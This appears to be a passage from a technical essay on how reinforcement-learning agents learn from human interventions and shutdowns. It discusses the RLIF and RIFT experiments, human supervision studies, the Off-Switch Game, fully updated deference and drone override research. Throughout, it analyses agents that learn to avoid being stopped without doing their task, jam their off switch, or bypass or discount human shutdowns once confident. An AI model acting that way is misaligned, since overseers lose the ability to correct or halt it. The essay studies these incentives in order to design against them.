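RLIF's reward would work very badly in the rainy warehouse. A robot that always sorts would score 0, the highest possible score, so any chance of rain would make going out score lower than sorting. With the ordinary rewards of the stepwise version, the robot switched to sorting only once people interrupted more than 16% of its trips. A robot that first jammed its off switch and then carried boxes would also score 0, so RLIF's reward gives it no reason to prefer sorting to jamming.

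### A lander that never lands

Even if every stop is justified, an agent can learn to avoid being stopped without doing its job. Pronovost and colleagues show this in Lunar Lander, with a simulated supervisor that stops the spacecraft when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground. In another simulated task, a running robot trained with RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

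To explain this, they describe each policy by the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each state. The policy's intervention rate is the average chance of a stop, weighted by those shares. Because this average is linear in those shares, the policies with the lowest possible rate form a flat side, or *face*, of the set of all policies described this way.

How many policies avoid intervention depends on the supervisor. If the supervisor stopped every action that differed from the best one, only the best policy would remain. If it stopped just one bad action in one state, almost every policy that avoided that action would remain, including many useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues call a supervisor *informative* to the extent that the remaining policies all earn about the same true reward. Avoiding interventions is a good training goal only when the supervisor is highly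 informative.

RLIF also encourages the agent to act somewhat randomly. Pronovost and colleagues prove that when this encouragement is weak and some policies avoid all stops, RLIF chooses among those policies as if the task had no reward. For example, it treats hovering and landing as equally good if neither leads to a stop.

Their remedy, *RIFT*, starts from a *prior policy*, π₀, which already knows something about the task. In the experiments it came from imitating demonstrations. At each step, the agent's reward is

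−φ(s, a) − ω D[π(s) ‖ π₀(s)],

where φ is the chance that the supervisor intervenes, D measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from those of the prior policy, and ω is a small weight, usually 0.001. Among policies that avoid stops, the agent now favours those that take actions the prior policy considers likely. A prior policy that usually heads for the landing pad therefore gives the agent a reason to land.

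Pronovost and colleagues compared the two methods under several kinds of supervision. They scored each trained policy with the supervisor removed, so the policies had to complete the task and not just avoid being stopped.

| Supervision during training | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stops arrive at once | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stops arrive 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Stops arrive 20 steps late | 0.35 | 0.99 |
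| Stops arrive 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Supervisor misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Unnecessary stops in 90% of runs | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Unnecessary stops in 99% of runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |

RLIF's margins of error are about 0.2 in most rows, so its smaller ups and downs mean little, but its collapse at 32 steps is clear. By then, the penalty falls on an action that may have had nothing to do with the mistake. RLIF has no other source of information about the task, whereas RIFT still has the prior policy.

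How well the remedy works depends on how good that policy is. Pronovost and colleagues built one by training an agent from scratch only on the intervention signal. It landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its performance, because the policy contained no information that the interventions didn't. They also prove that no rule for choosing among the remaining policies can always be right, because whichever policy it picks, some reward function would make another one better. RIFT also doesn't correct for what the supervisor overlooks. With a supervisor that judged only the horizontal part of the flight, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground.

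The last two rows of the table come closest to testing a mixture of meaningful and meaningless stops. RIFT performs well until nearly every run contains a meaningless stop. But those stops were about equally likely at every step, whatever the lander was doing, so they did little to bias it towards one behaviour over another. The rain, by contrast, stops only one of the warehouse robot's two jobs.

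RIFT would not help with that. If the prior policy goes out nine times in ten when the robot is Inside, a robot that always sorts incurs a penalty of 0.0023 per step for departing from that policy, with ω at 0.001. A robot that always goes out loses an average of 0.25 per step to rain stops. RIFT would therefore keep the robot indoors, just as RLIF would. Staying close to a prior policy helps an agent choose between ways of avoiding interventions, but it doesn't identify interventions that the agent shouldn't avoid.

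An agent can sometimes find a new way to do the job. When Pronovost and colleagues had the supervisor stop even some of the expert's own landings, RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed. The warehouse robot can't find an alternative, because every way of fetching a box takes it into the rain.

### When people step in

All the supervisors in those experiments were programs. The standard one used values from a trained expert to compare each action with the best action, and intervened if the difference was too large. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people behave like this. Eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks.

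People tended to take over when the robot had stalled or slipped back over several steps. Its latest action was about as good just before they stepped in as at other times. If that is typical, an intervention is evidence about the last few seconds rather than the last action, and penalizing the last action often punishes the wrong thing. In that case, the late stops in Pronovost and colleagues' experiments may be closer to normal supervision than the immediate ones.

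The evidence for this has limits. Participants were asked to intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow, which may partly explain why they responded to slow progress. Their timing was also hard to predict. A model based on stalled progress flagged 61% of the steps on which people were intervening, but people were intervening on only 17.5% of the steps it flagged. A model based on the quality of single actions did worse, at 45% and 11%.

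The corrections were often poor. The researchers estimated that the action a person chose led to the goal in about three times as many steps as the best action, compared with about twice as many for human demonstrations. In 30% of the corrections, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. The person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

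Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion worth exploring. Their method gives the robot a small bonus for the actions the person took during an intervention, whereas RLIF penalises what the robot did before the person stepped in.

A bonus for corrected steps could easily teach the robot to seek interventions. Suppose the bonus is 0.2 per step and a correction lasts ten steps. An ordinary learning algorithm would credit up to 2 units of extra reward to the actions that got the robot stuck. To prevent this, Teegavarapu and colleagues train two critics. One estimates future reward from the task alone. The other adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first critic's estimate for all later steps, so the actions that led to the intervention get no credit for the bonus. With a single critic, the robot succeeded less often as the bonus grew.

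Four people also supervised the training of six methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn either task in the 8,000 or 12,000 steps available, and the method with the bonus did best. Short training runs favour methods that learn quickly, so RLIF might have improved with more steps.

Supervision takes up people's time, so some designers penalise interventions. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out to maximise task reward minus a penalty for each step on which a person intervenes. They trained a program to step in when the robot's progress stalls. Across five tasks with a real robot arm, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and success rose from 81% to 88%. The robot still received corrections, but more of them came from the program. A low rate of human intervention is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned to work without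 help.

### Reading a shutdown as evidence

A penalty gives an agent a reason to prevent interventions as well as to behave better. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an agent that learns from being switched off without a penalty. The agent is unsure what its designer values, and it treats the person's decision to switch it off as information about those values.

The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and let them decide whether to switch it off. Let u be the plan's true value to the person, where being switched off has value 0. If the person knows u and decides correctly, leaving the decision to them is worth E[max(u, 0)] to the robot. This is at least as much as the robot gets from acting at once, which is worth E[u], or from switching itself off, which is worth 0.

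Because somebody might be in the way, the robot at the entrance to the aisle estimates that going ahead is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. The expected value of going ahead at once is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If a person who can see the aisle makes the decision, the expected value is 0.8. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep its off switch working, unlike a robot with a compensatory reward.

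The robot can benefit from leaving the decision to a person who sometimes makes mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether or not going ahead is a mistake, leaving it to them is worth 0.8 − 1.2e. This is more than the 0.4 expected from going ahead without asking, as long as e is less than a third. Suppose e is 0.1 and the person switches the robot off. By Bayes' rule, the probability that going ahead was a mistake rises from 0.2 to 0.69. The expected value of going ahead falls to about −1.1, so the robot now has its own reason to stay off.

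The main objection is that the robot defers only while it is unsure. Suppose experience has lowered its estimated probability of a mistake to 0.02. Going ahead is worth 0.94, while leaving the decision to a person who is wrong one time in ten is worth 0.88, so the robot expects to do better by bypassing the switch. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once an agent has learned all it expects to learn from people, their objections no longer give it a reason to stop.

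That might be acceptable if the robot's confidence were always justified, but its designer may have left collisions with people out of the possibilities it considers. In that case, no number of shutdowns could teach it that the aisle is dangerous. It would attribute each shutdown to human error, and the more often people stopped it, the less it would trust them.

Shutdowns for rain also weaken the evidence. Suppose it rains half the time, the person always switches the robot off in the rain, and the robot can't see the sky. After a shutdown, the robot's probability that going ahead was a mistake rises only from 0.2 to 0.30. The expected value of going ahead is still about 0.1, so by the robot's estimate the shutdown was slightly unhelpful. If the person told the robot the reason, that probability would stay at 0.2 after a stop for rain and rise to 0.69 after a stop for danger.

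Agents can also learn from people's judgements without maximising a reward. In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) trained an agent to predict which of two actions its "parent" would prefer, and to act on that prediction. They tested it in Leike and colleagues' off-switch gridworld, which has a button that disables interruptions. After 50 questions to the parent, pressing the button was not among the agent's preferred actions in any of 100 trials. But the parent was a program that gave perfect feedback, and Frye and Feige assume that a parent would never favour avoiding an interruption. The trials therefore don't test whether real people would express this preference reliably.

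### Interruptions the agent can expect

Orseau and Armstrong left scheduled interruptions, such as the nightly stop at two o'clock, for future work. They thought that getting a robot to prepare for such a stop without resisting it might need a completely different solution from theirs.

In the stepwise version, suppose a robot that stops Outside blocks a loading door all night, and the reward function subtracts 5 for this. A robot that learns as if nobody will interrupt it values going out at 4.74 at any hour, because that value is calculated as if the robot will then carry a box in. It will therefore go out one step before two o'clock and block the door.

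If the designer instead treats the nightly stop as part of the task and gives the robot a clock, the robot can learn to be indoors by two. It loses only about 0.07 by sorting once instead of going out. But it also learns that it loses a night's work when it is stopped, which gives it a reason to jam the switch.

A compensatory reward can separate the two effects. The designer gives the robot extra reward to make up for the lost working time but not for the blocked door. A well-prepared robot then loses only the 0.07 from a stop, but would lose about 0.47 by spending a step jamming the switch. As long as the extra reward is about the right size and the stops are far apart, the robot has a reason to prepare for them but not to resist them. Designers similarly want a robot whose actions have been changed by whisky to plan for that change.

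*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after an override. In the simulation, a drone has to reach a destination among ten moving aircraft, and a pilot or safety system sometimes takes control briefly and then hands it back. The drone's sensors show only part of the scene, so its neural network keeps a running memory of what it has observed. This memory keeps changing during an override, while the pilot or safety system chooses the actions.

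To test whether the changed memory does harm by itself, Conrad and colleagues copied it into a matching, uninterrupted drone at the same point in its flight. The collision rate rose by 4.6%. Erasing the memory at handback made matters worse, because the drone also lost useful information.

To reduce collisions after a supervisor returns control, researchers trained a drone with random overrides lasting 5 to 20 steps and gave it two extra inputs: the action it had last proposed and a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced that action. They counted flights in which the interrupted drone collided after regaining control but an otherwise identical, uninterrupted one did not. These made up 15% of flights with an ordinary network and 4% to 6% with the three networks designed to use the extra inputs. The ordinary network had trained with the same overrides, so exposure to interruptions can't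 explain the difference. Performance without interruptions did not suffer.

In a small test, one human operator interrupted 40 flights per network, at less regular moments. On about 65% of flights with the ordinary network, the interrupted drone failed its mission while its uninterrupted counterpart succeeded. With the new networks, this happened on 21% to 25% of flights. All the tests used simplified two-dimensional simulations.

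During an override, nobody carries out the drone's proposed actions, so Conrad and colleagues don't use those steps to make the actions more or less likely. But the critic still learns from the rewards during the override, and those rewards affect how the algorithm evaluates earlier actions. The drone could therefore still have learned to avoid overrides if they had depended on how it flew. The experiment doesn't test this, because the overrides came at random times in training.

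It also doesn't test preparation for a scheduled stop, because the flag signals an override only after it has begun. A natural next experiment would replace the flag with a countdown and measure whether the drone reaches a safe position in time and whether it tries to prevent the override.

### Adapting to one interruption and learning from many

After training, the drone's network no longer changes. Its memory lets it adapt to an override during a flight, but this adaptation doesn't carry over to the next flight. Interruption bias arises during training, when many interruptions change the network.

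The same distinction matters for language models that carry out tasks for users. A researcher can have a simulated user interrupt a task to add, change or withdraw a request, then measure whether the model stops when told to, keeps the work that is still useful and completes the revised task. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change during this process, so the test can't show whether the model would learn to avoid interruptions. A test of whether a model tampers with a shutdown mechanism in a single session can't show this either.

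Bias could enter later if a developer used the interrupted sessions as training data. Some users interrupt a long answer because it is wrong, and others because they have to catch a train. If the developer scored every interrupted session as a failure, the model could learn to avoid long answers even where users need them. This could happen even if the model handled each interruption perfectly.

### What to hide, what to show and how to label it

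A designer therefore has to decide what to do with each kind of stop before training begins.

| Reason for the stop | Treatment | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, during a temporary period of supervision | Hide it from learning | A mark on the interrupted step |
| Near collision | Show it as a penalty or as evidence | The reason, and when the mistake began |
| Driving too fast in the rain | Show it, but count it against the speed | The speed and the state of the floor |
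| Nightly stop | Show the time, and pay for lost work | A clock |
| The operator took over to demonstrate something | Show the operator's actions, but not as a reward for needing help | Which actions were the operator's |

If rain stops will always be part of the job, the robot should treat them like the nightly stop, even though they don't indicate whether it behaved well.

The operator knows the reason for a stop when making it, so that is the best time to record it. Two buttons might be enough, one for "not your fault" and one for "don't do that". But people will sometimes press the wrong one, and the two mistakes have different effects on what the agent learns.

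In the warehouse example with rain and near collisions, the designer hides rain stops and penalises near collisions by 10. If operators mislabel just 2% of rain stops as near collisions, the average for the long route falls below 0.6 and the robot goes back to sorting. By contrast, they would have to mislabel nearly two-thirds of near collisions as rain before the aisle looked better than the long route.

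With a penalty of 4, the robot tolerates more mislabelled rain stops, about 4%, but the aisle becomes the best choice once operators mislabel about 21% of near collisions. A larger penalty makes the robot safer when operators overlook danger, but more likely to sort too much when they blame it for stops caused by rain. In this warehouse, the designer should probably choose the larger penalty, since a robot that sorts too much leaves boxes outside, while one that prefers the aisle may injure somebody.
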